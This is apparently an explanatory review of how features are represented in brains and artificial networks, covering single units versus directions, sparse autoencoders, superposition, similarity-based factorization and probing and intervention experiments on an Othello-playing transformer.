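Many units in brains and artificial networks respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. For example, one unit in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a unit is hard to label, but a weighted sum of several units may respond only to cats. Each choice of weights defines a direction in the activity space, and a single unit is the direction in which its own weight is 1 and all the others are 0. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) asked whether directions across many units are easier to interpret than single units.

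### Scoring how interpretable a direction is

Klindt and colleagues defined an interpretability index so that they would not have to judge every direction by eye. For each direction, they find the five images in a data set that produce the most activity along it, then average the similarity of every pair among the five. The index is high if all five images show red cars, and low if three show cats and two show lorries. Their main similarity measure compares the responses that two images produce in another image network.

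Klindt and colleagues checked this measure against an experiment by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues. In that experiment, people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues had a program choose the new image that was most similar to any of the nine strong ones. Its choices agreed moderately well with people's for units in the early layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, reaching 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because agreement was better there than in later layers, the researchers studied a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

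They tried several ways of finding directions. The best was K-means, which sorts the images into K groups with similar activity patterns and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Higher index values are better, though the scale is arbitrary. K-means directions averaged −0.0159, the best sparse autoencoder (a method explained below) averaged −0.0188, and single units scored lower than both. The advantage of directions over units was largest when the researchers measured similarity by colour and smallest when they used category labels.

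Klindt and colleagues found similar results in visual cortex. They used recordings from 449 sites in macaque IT and 159 neurons in a macaque face area, as well as brain scans of eight people who each saw at least 9,000 photographs. In all three data sets, the K-means directions were more interpretable than single neurons or voxels. In the human scans, the directions also carried over better between people and between sessions. Irina Higgins and colleagues had earlier used the face-area recordings to argue that individual neurons encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. The K-means directions matched such properties even better than the neurons did.

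However, k-means has a built-in advantage on this test. It groups images that produce similar patterns, and similar images tend to produce similar patterns in almost any network. The gap between directions and units existed before training, although training shifted what the directions captured from low-level properties such as colour towards categories. K-means also assigns each image to a single group, whereas most photographs contain many features. Finally, the index measures whether the images that score highest along a direction look alike, not whether the network uses that direction.

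In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared how easily people could interpret single units and directions. They chose 80 units from all depths of a ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's activity for those images into ten non-negative directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants did much the same task as in Zimmermann's experiment, with either the unit's images or the direction's. Across 15,720 responses from 560 people, the directions were significantly easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers.

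Colin and colleagues also set the activity of a unit or along a direction to zero and measured how far the network's score for the image fell. It fell significantly more for directions. This is some evidence that the network uses directions, but the comparison may be unfair because removing a direction changes many units at once.

### More features than units

If features are directions, an activity pattern is a weighted sum of them. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write this as

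a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ

where a(x) is the pattern for input x, φᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. A later unit can read feature i by using φᵢ as its weights. The readout is exact if all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, but two units have room for only two directions at right angles.

A network can represent more features than it has units if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, two units can encode three features, "cat", "car" and "tree", as directions 120 degrees apart.

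| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat readout | Car readout | Tree readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the cat is present, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When a cat and a car are both present, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The rectifier removes the −1, but the readouts for the cat and the car are still half their true strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every readout is 0.

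Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely present together. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of images, about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. If each occurs in 30% of images, that share rises to about a third.

Masip and colleagues also give a measure of how much of the space each feature has to itself, its allocated capacity:

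Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / [(φᵢ·φ₁)² + (φᵢ·φ₂)² + … + (φᵢ·φₙ)²]

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the example, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of units.

A network can have units without a clear label even if it doesn't use superposition. For example, two features in two units could lie at right angles to each other but between the unit axes, so that each unit responds to both features. In Klindt and colleagues' experiment on a layer of 256 units, 128 directions were about as interpretable as 512, so the result did not depend on having more features than units.

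### How sparse autoencoders look for directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another network's activity patterns. An encoder turns each pattern into a longer list of feature activities, and a decoder rebuilds the pattern as a weighted sum of learned directions:

z = rectifier(Ea + b)

rebuilt pattern = Dz

E and D are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets, and each column of D is one direction. In the original form, training minimises

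‖a − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty favours descriptions that use few features.

The penalty also lets the method choose between sets of directions that rebuild the patterns equally well. In the table above, the three true directions describe each single-object image with a total activity of 1. A decoder with four directions, one each for an increase and a decrease in each unit, could also rebuild every pattern, but describing the car image would take 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another. The total activity would average 1.24 over the three single-object images, so training would move the decoder toward the true directions.

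The encoder has only one step of weighted sums and rectification, so in this example it underestimates the cat and car features when they appear together. A slower search would find the right values, because if feature activities can't be negative, the only way to produce the pattern (0.5, 0.87) with at most two features is for cat and car to each have an activity of 1. This kind of search, called sparse coding, is older than sparse autoencoders, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes it as a more consistent way to find concepts.

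Some ambiguities remain with any method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, rebuilding the patterns cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If cats and cars appeared only together in images, the network would produce only the sum of their two directions, and any two directions with that sum would rebuild the patterns equally well.

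### Is the recovered set the only one?

Two autoencoders trained on the same patterns from different random starting weights learn partly different features. A broad feature in a small autoencoder can also split into several narrow ones in a larger one. These findings make it hard to treat any one list of features as the network's own. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links a feature's stability to how crowded its surroundings are.

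*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best recent argument for a single underlying set of directions. It assumes that every pattern is exactly a sum of at most K of M directions, that the directions are different enough to tell apart, and that the inputs cover the combinations of K features richly enough. Under these assumptions, it proves that no other set of directions can describe every pattern with fewer than K features at a time. A set with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K features for some inputs, and a set that matches both M and K must be the original set.

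Real autoencoders have far fewer directions than there are concepts, and they rebuild patterns only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, such an autoencoder approximately recovers the most common features in its training data, and that larger ones recover more. If someone with a tiny vocabulary always saw a tree next to a pavement, one word for the pair would save space. But to describe a tree by itself, they would also need a word for "no pavement", and separate words for the tree and the pavement would then be better.

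The theory predicts that many features persist as autoencoders grow. Peng and colleagues tested this with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature autoencoders had a match in all five larger sizes. Between autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized autoencoders and returned in the largest, which the theory also predicts.

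This is good evidence that much of what autoencoders find is more than an accident of training. It falls well short of showing that the features are unique, since 30% did not persist and, on different data, 41–74% had no match. The proof also assumes that patterns are sums of sparse directions. Methods with other assumptions, such as K-means, will find other directions in the same layer.

Some laboratories have become less interested in finding complete lists of features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a case in which the method that worked was to subtract the activity for one prompt from the activity for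 another. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole models into components to research with nearer-term uses in safety.

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a version that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation. A practical difficulty is that someone still has to work out what each feature means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an alternative that turns activity into text.

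### Features that lie on curves

Some properties do not fit on a single line. The orientation of an edge has no largest value, because turning the edge far enough brings it back to where it started. When units are broadly tuned, their activity patterns for different orientations lie roughly on a circle, and neither of the circle's two axes represents orientation by itself.

A sparse autoencoder has to cover such a circle with separate straight directions. If it has eight evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, it misses about 15% of the pattern's squared length for an orientation halfway between two of them. With 32 directions, it misses about 1%. More directions always reduce the error, so a larger autoencoder may learn 32 features where the network has one property that varies smoothly. Some of the feature splitting in large autoencoders could come from such curves.

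*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) proposes a block-sparse method for visual concepts. A block-sparse code divides directions into groups, of which only a few are active at once, but activity within an active group can take any combination of values. A group of two directions could represent the whole circle, and larger groups could represent curved surfaces. The method still assumes that a few groups are enough to describe each image.

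### Finding dimensions from similarities alone

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) cannot show whether features lie in single units or along other directions, because a rotation changes what every unit responds to but leaves the distances between activity patterns the same. RSA can also miss superposition. For example, the two units in the table encode three features, while another system might use three units, one for each feature. For a blank image and the three single-object images, the squared distances are 1 or 3 in the two-unit system and 1 or 2 in the three-unit system. The larger value occurs for the same pairs in both, so the two representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) have a Pearson correlation of 1. The difference appears with images that combine features. An image of all three objects produces the same pattern as a blank image in the two-unit system but not in the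 three-unit system.

Extra assumptions can nevertheless select particular dimensions from a table of similarities. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, look for a table W that satisfies

S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative entries in W

where S contains the similarity of every pair of stimuli. Each row of W describes one stimulus, and each column is a dimension. The similarity of two stimuli is then the sum of what they share on each dimension.

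An invented example shows how much the ban on negative numbers can matter. In it, the similarity of two pictures is the number of properties they share, counting only category and colour.

| | White cat | Black cat | White van | Black van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| White van | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Black van | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The white cat and the black van have a similarity of zero, as do the black cat and the white van. Without negative numbers, contributions can't cancel, so the two pictures in each of these pairs can't share a dimension. This means no dimension can include more than two pictures. The other four pairs each have a similarity of 1, so each needs its own dimension. With four dimensions, the only exact solution is one dimension each for cats, vans, white things and black things. A method that allowed negative numbers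 could rotate the category and colour axes by any angle and fit the table just as well.

The solution is not always unique. If two pictures have the values (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two dimensions, rotating both by 10 degrees gives about (1.80, 1.33) and (0.64, 2.14). The similarities stay the same and no value becomes negative. In the first example, the zeros made the solution unique. In simulations by Mahner and colleagues, the method recovered the true dimensions well when each item belonged to only a few of them, and less well when items were spread over many.

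They chose the number of dimensions by hiding some of the similarities and testing how well each number of dimensions predicted them. This gave between 2 and 268 dimensions across seven data sets, which included data from human judgements, macaque IT and an image model. People's similarity judgements of the 92 pictures from the 2008 comparison between monkeys and humans produced a dimension that separated animate from inanimate things. Dimensions from word associations also predicted separate ratings of the words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness.

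The method can also make hypothesis tests more sensitive. RSA compares a hypothesis about one property, such as animacy, with distances that depend on every property. Mahner and colleagues instead compared the hypothesis with the best-matching dimension. In simulations, they detected true properties at higher noise levels than RSA could, particularly properties that had little effect on the overall similarities. They gave their method the true number of dimensions, which a researcher with real data would have to estimate.

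The dimensions were stable when the researchers restarted the method 30 times on the same data, with an average reliability above 0.82 in every data set. But all the runs made the same assumptions, so stability is not evidence that they are right. With too many dimensions, the method can also fit noise, and the extra dimensions may still look meaningful. W gives values for stimuli, not weights for units, so finding a dimension in the population still requires looking for a matching direction.

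### Evidence that unit axes matter

Rotating activity patterns preserves the distances between them but can change how the network processes them. A rectifier acts on each unit separately, so it turns the pattern (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pattern is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the rectifier doesn't change. The next layer can compensate for a rotation after the rectifier, but generally not for one before it. Researchers therefore call the unit axes a privileged basis. Klindt and colleagues suggest that units often active while others are silent should be the most interpretable, since they have to carry information alone. As this predicts, units in their image network whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the population had a lower interpretability index.

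Single neurons in the brain can also be easier to describe than mixed selectivity suggests. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in macaque V1, the primary visual cortex, and 205 in the later area V4. For each neuron, they trained a network to predict its responses and used this "digital twin" to search 1.2 million photographs for the 15 that should excite it most and the 15 that should excite it least. A language model wrote a short description of what each set had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, pictures made from the description of the most exciting photographs raised the predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs did so for about 10%.

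The digital twin supplied the responses to the new pictures, so the result depends on how accurate the twin is outside ordinary photographs. A description of a neuron's extreme responses may also leave out much about its responses in between. Even if a neuron is easy to describe, some direction across many neurons could be easier to describe.

In artificial networks, the case for single units has grown much stronger in recent months. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for units like the one that responds to cats and cars. Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, helped to publish the original examples. After ordinary improvements to the design of the same image network, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language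 model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the cases had one main job and 2–4% remained unexplained. (The audit counted a unit's positive and negative activity separately.)

Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures arise when a unit's role expands to cover related things. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters together. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that units in language models are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) finds this work convincing in many ways but notes that such research was originally meant to anticipate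 unexpected behaviour. A description based on familiar text may not cover what a unit does in untested situations.

Part of the disagreement comes from labelling units by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each unit in a language model adds to the output. One unit in Llama 3.1 responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospel of John. The topics have little in common, but the unit makes the word "John" more likely in both. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

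The distinction between units and directions is less sharp in a transformer, because a single unit in one population corresponds to a direction in another. Each unit in a feed-forward layer multiplies its activity by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. A researcher who records the residual stream may therefore need a direction across thousands of units to find what one unit in an earlier layer added.

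Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single units could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Separate functions in mixed populations

A network can keep two functions separate even if every unit contributes to both. In the earlier invented table of cats and vans, the sum of units 1 and 2 encodes category and their difference encodes colour. After either unit is silenced, no threshold on the other can separate cats from vans, but a threshold of 5 still separates black from white. Removing a single unit therefore never damages colour alone. Fixing the sum at its average, 10, without changing the difference removes category and preserves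 colour, because both white things then produce the pattern (2, 8) and both black things produce (8, 2). Setting the difference to zero without changing the sum removes colour and preserves category, with (7, 7) for both cats and (3, 3) for both vans.

Neuroscientists speak of a double dissociation when one kind of damage impairs function A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for double dissociations in subspaces, which are sets of directions. They trained small recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into the next time step, on 11 tasks from cognitive experiments. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report the stronger of two stimuli.

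Saha and colleagues trained a transformation of the network's activity that put what each of the two tasks needed into its own subspace and everything else into a third. They then set the activity in one task's subspace to zero at every time step, transformed the activity back and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their index is high if removing each task's subspace lowers accuracy only on that task.

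| How the tasks were separated | Networks with softplus units | Networks with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| By single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smoothed rectifier, while tanh outputs can be positive or negative, so the difference between the two kinds of network fits the idea that rectifiers favour the unit axes. In the tanh networks, even a trained search for the best division of the units raised the index only to 0.08, so dividing the units showed little of the separation that a rotation revealed. That separation is still incomplete, since an index of 0.47 is compatible with considerable damage to the other task.

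The researchers used the same approach to separate content from style in image models. They trained the transformation on pictures of the same scene in different artistic styles and of different scenes in the same style, then tested it on new pictures. In one model, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share its style as those in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with single units. Most other image models showed the same pattern, but ResNets did not separate style well. In language models, subspaces also separated sentence structure from meaning much better than single units did.

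The style subspace predicted activity in early visual areas better than the content subspace did, while the content subspace was better for higher visual areas. In the brain's language regions, the meaning subspace predicted activity better than the sentence-structure subspace did, but the complete activity patterns predicted it best.

The evidence from the recurrent networks is the strongest, because the researchers removed each subspace and measured the effect on behaviour. For the image and language models, they measured only which inputs lay close together. They also specified which two functions to separate, so the results do not show that content and style, or structure and meaning, are the divisions those networks use.

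## A network trained on Othello moves: encoded, readable and used information

Kriegeskorte's full definition requires a pattern to carry information about something and later processing to use that information. A small network trained on the board game Othello is good for testing these two requirements separately, because researchers know the board state after every move, can record every unit, and can change any pattern. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network to find out whether a model that only predicts the next item in a sequence forms an internal record of the process that produced the sequence.

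Othello begins with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. The players take turns to place a disc, and each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change many squares. A list of moves does not record the current colour of any disc.

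### What a probe finds in the network

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each game as a sequence of moves, using a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 units per layer to predict the next word. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of new positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they removed every game that started with one of the four possible opening moves and trained the network again. The retrained network made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

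They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white from the activity in one layer. Some probes were linear, and others were small two-layer networks. The table shows the lowest error rate across layers. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
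| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control, because its activity contains traces of the moves and a powerful enough probe could in principle work out the board from them. The two-layer probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its success on the trained networks depended on processing those networks had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network encodes the board, but in an essentially nonlinear format.

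Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. They used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty was right 99.6% of the time in its best layer, while the linear probe for black, white or empty reached only 75.0%.

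| Player to move | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | yours |
| White | yours | mine |

To see why the labels matter, suppose that each activity pattern is the sum of one part that depends on whose turn it is and another that depends on whether the disc belongs to the player to move. The two patterns for a black disc (black to move and mine, white to move and yours) then have the same sum as the two patterns for a white disc. No weighted sum can therefore separate black from white, just as none could pick out "a white cat or a black van". A two-layer probe can combine the two parts, which would explain why it succeeded. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, so the linear probe for black and white may have learned little more than which squares were occupied.

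The new labels also suit the task better, since the rules are the same for both players and a move's legality depends on who owns the surrounding discs. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. Whether the unit is a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance depends on which quantity the researcher treats as the feature.

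Linear directions also made it easier to trace how the network builds its representation of the board. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions in a sequence, pass on which squares players have already used. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's heads and 98.9% after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a code that marks discs as "mine" or "yours".

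Later work supports the linear result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% accuracy in the late layers and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. The models also learned very similar board features. The evidence now contradicts the original claim that the format is nonlinear, but it strengthens the claim that the network encodes the board.

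### Why decodable information may not be represented

A probe with 99.6% accuracy shows that the board is easy to read from the network's activity, but the network might not use that information to choose its moves. Philosophers and neuroscientists had already argued about whether the brain uses the information that researchers can decode from it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, which treats successful decoding as strong evidence about what a pattern represents.

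Defenders of the dictum usually argue that the next neuron could read whatever a linear decoder can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even a linear decoder is "informationally greedy". It uses any difference between two conditions that helps it tell them apart, whether or not the brain responds to that difference, and researchers seldom know which difference it used.

Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons with similar preferred orientations sit together in columns. Decoders can recover the orientation of a striped pattern from brain scans of V1, although each voxel in the scan is wider than a column. The decoders may use a slight imbalance in how voxels sample the columns, a large-scale bias across V1, or activity caused by the edges of the picture. V1 represents orientation, but the decoders' success does not show that they use the same signal as the brain.

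Decoding can also rank brain regions in the wrong order. Most neurons in the motion area V5 respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet in one scanning study, a decoder identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. Nor does a failure to decode reliably show that information is absent. Single neurons in a monkey's anterior face areas strongly encode a face's identity, but researchers could not decode it from scans of the same areas. Similarly, the linear probes for black and white discs failed because the information was present in a different form from the one they tested.

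One possible repair to the dictum is to check whether decoding is related to behaviour. Mark Williams and colleagues scanned people while they judged the category of shapes. A decoder could recover the category from both early visual areas and a later object area, but only the later area held better information on trials where people answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as some evidence that the brain uses the information, but not as enough, because information in a region can predict behaviour even if other regions must reformat it before it can be used.

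They propose using the geometry of the patterns to predict behaviour through a psychological model. For example, people take longer to categorise a picture if its activity pattern lies close to the boundary between two categories, as models of decision-making predict. This test is more demanding than decoding, but it is still correlational, because a region that received a copy of the relevant patterns without passing it on could show the same relationship with reaction times.

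### Changing the board inside the network

In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle reserve the capitalised word for information that a system uses. In their causal test, the researcher states a hypothesis about how later processing reads a pattern, disturbs the pattern, and checks whether the system's abilities change as predicted.

Prince and colleagues show why this test is needed even when a model predicts brain responses well. They used two regressions to predict the average response of one person's fusiform face area from the same layer of AlexNet, a version of the network that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had compared with IT. One regression could use any weights, while the other allowed only positive weights and favoured using few units. Both predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then silenced the 1% of units with the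 most weight in each regression and measured how much worse the network became at recognising each of 1,000 categories.

The two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149. Silencing the units from the sparse, positive regression impaired performance on several categories whose photographs often contain faces, such as trombones, while silencing those from the other regression impaired performance on categories such as container ships. Two models with similar scores can therefore imply very different claims about what the brain region does. The experiment damaged only the network, so we can't tell from it which claim is right, though the effects of damage to the face area in people suggest that the claim implied by the sparse, positive regression is more plausible.

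Li and colleagues had run a causal test on the Othello network. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square to change, for instance from white to black. They then kept the input moves the same and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the two-layer probe's output matched the altered board. If the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board.

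To score the predictions, they took the network's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. These two counts are always equal, so each wrong choice counts as two errors. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler method, adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity in each layer.

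| Change to the board | Errors with no intervention | Errors using the two-layer probe | Errors using linear directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 | |
| One square changes, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 | |
| One disc changes colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

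Each figure is an average over test positions. Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.10 means that the predictions were completely correct for at least 95% of the positions. The network cannot have seen the unreachable positions in training, because no sequence of legal moves could produce them. It still predicted the legal moves in those positions, so it must apply something like the rules to the board it encodes.

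The network's activity and its predicted moves both depend on the input sequence, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. No probe can rule out this possibility, but the interventions do, because they change the activity while keeping the input fixed.

Li and colleagues also used the method to find which squares matter for a particular prediction. They changed the encoded state of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were nearly always those that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if that network had learned something about strategy.

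### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can produce an effect through a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose a unit has an activity of 4 for vans and 6 for cats, and a later unit receives the amount by which this activity exceeds 8, so it receives nothing for any real picture. If a researcher raises the first unit's activity to 12 while the network processes a van, the later unit receives 4 and may push the output towards "cat". The first unit encodes the category, and changing its activity can change the answer, but the network does not use it to classify real pictures.

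A researcher could avoid this mistake by replacing the van's value of 4 with 6, the value for a cat, which would correctly have no effect. But keeping each unit within its normal range is not always enough. In the earlier table of cats and vans, the first two units respond to a white cat with 4 and 10, and the first unit reaches 10 for a black cat. Raising the first unit to 10 for the white cat gives the pattern (10, 10), in which each value is normal but the combination never occurs. Replacing a whole pattern, or its component along a chosen direction, with one recorded from another input is usually safer.

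Unusual stimuli raise a similar problem in animals. Frogs snap at cardboard shapes that move like worms, which suggests that they detect prey by features the cardboard shares with a worm. Baker and colleagues point out that this inference fails if the frog processes the cardboard by a different mechanism from the one it uses for real worms.

An intervention can also fail to reveal that a network uses a pattern. In the Othello network, changing a disc in one layer was often not enough. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after they had repeated it in later layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still have access to information from before the intervention, or that the network may repair its own calculations. A researcher who changed only one layer and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that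 the network ignores the board.

The pushes in the Othello experiments may have moved some activity beyond its normal range, but this probably doesn't explain the results. Disruption would usually make the network's predictions worse, and it would be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the moves that are legal on the altered board in a thousand different positions.

The interventions don't show whether the network always relies on the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which a probe could recover every square with the earliest in which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first. This happened more often towards the end, even when the probe had to recover only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made each move legal.

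Changing the encoded board late in a game still changed the predictions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the intervention, even though most empty squares are legal moves by then and simpler calculations might be enough. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it. In either case, the board influences the output but does not determine it alone.

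### Four dimensions of representation

The Othello experiments measured several relationships between activity, board and moves. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) offer a common vocabulary for such relationships in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They write s for the feature of interest, n for other features and r for the neural response, and distinguish four dimensions.

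The first three use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about s once r is known, and the mutual information I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) is how much knowing r reduces uncertainty about s on average.

- **Sensitivity** is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- **Specificity** is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for.
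- **Invariance** is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s). It is 1 if, once the feature is fixed, the other features make no further difference to the response.
- **Functionality** means that later processes use the information the response carries. It is a causal matter, so no formula for mutual information can establish it.

Suppose a picture shows a cat or a van, in black or white, with all four combinations equally likely. The response has one bit for category and one for colour, so its entropy is 2 bits, while the entropy of category is 1 bit. The response reveals the category completely, so I(s;r) is 1 bit, sensitivity is 1/1 = 1 and specificity is 1/2 = 0.5. Once the category is fixed, colour accounts for all of the remaining 1 bit of variability, so invariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

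The next table compares this response with two others.

| Response | Sensitivity to category | Specificity to category | Invariance to colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit for category, one for colour | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One bit for category, one random | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One bit that is on only for white cats and black vans | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second response shows that specificity and invariance differ, since noise reduces specificity but does not make a response depend on colour. The third seems to carry no information about category, but anyone who already knows the colour can work out the category from it. Pohl and colleagues therefore also define conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), which is 1 for this response. Similarly, knowing that an Othello disc is "mine" reveals whether it is black or white only if one also knows whose turn it is.

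Functionality is the hardest of the four to establish in brains. A decoder may predict a person's choices from activity that has spilled over into a region that plays no part in the task, or from a region that monitors the person's own behaviour. Some studies reduce the problem by keeping the stimulus constant. When monkeys watched a rotating cylinder whose direction was ambiguous, activity in a motion area predicted which direction they would report. Direct stimulation provides stronger evidence. Daniel Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that preferred one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

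### Applying the four dimensions to the Othello network

A probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, because a better probe might recover more information. A square that is empty 53% of the time and otherwise equally likely to hold either player's disc has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. For such a square, 99.6% accuracy guarantees a sensitivity of at least 0.97.

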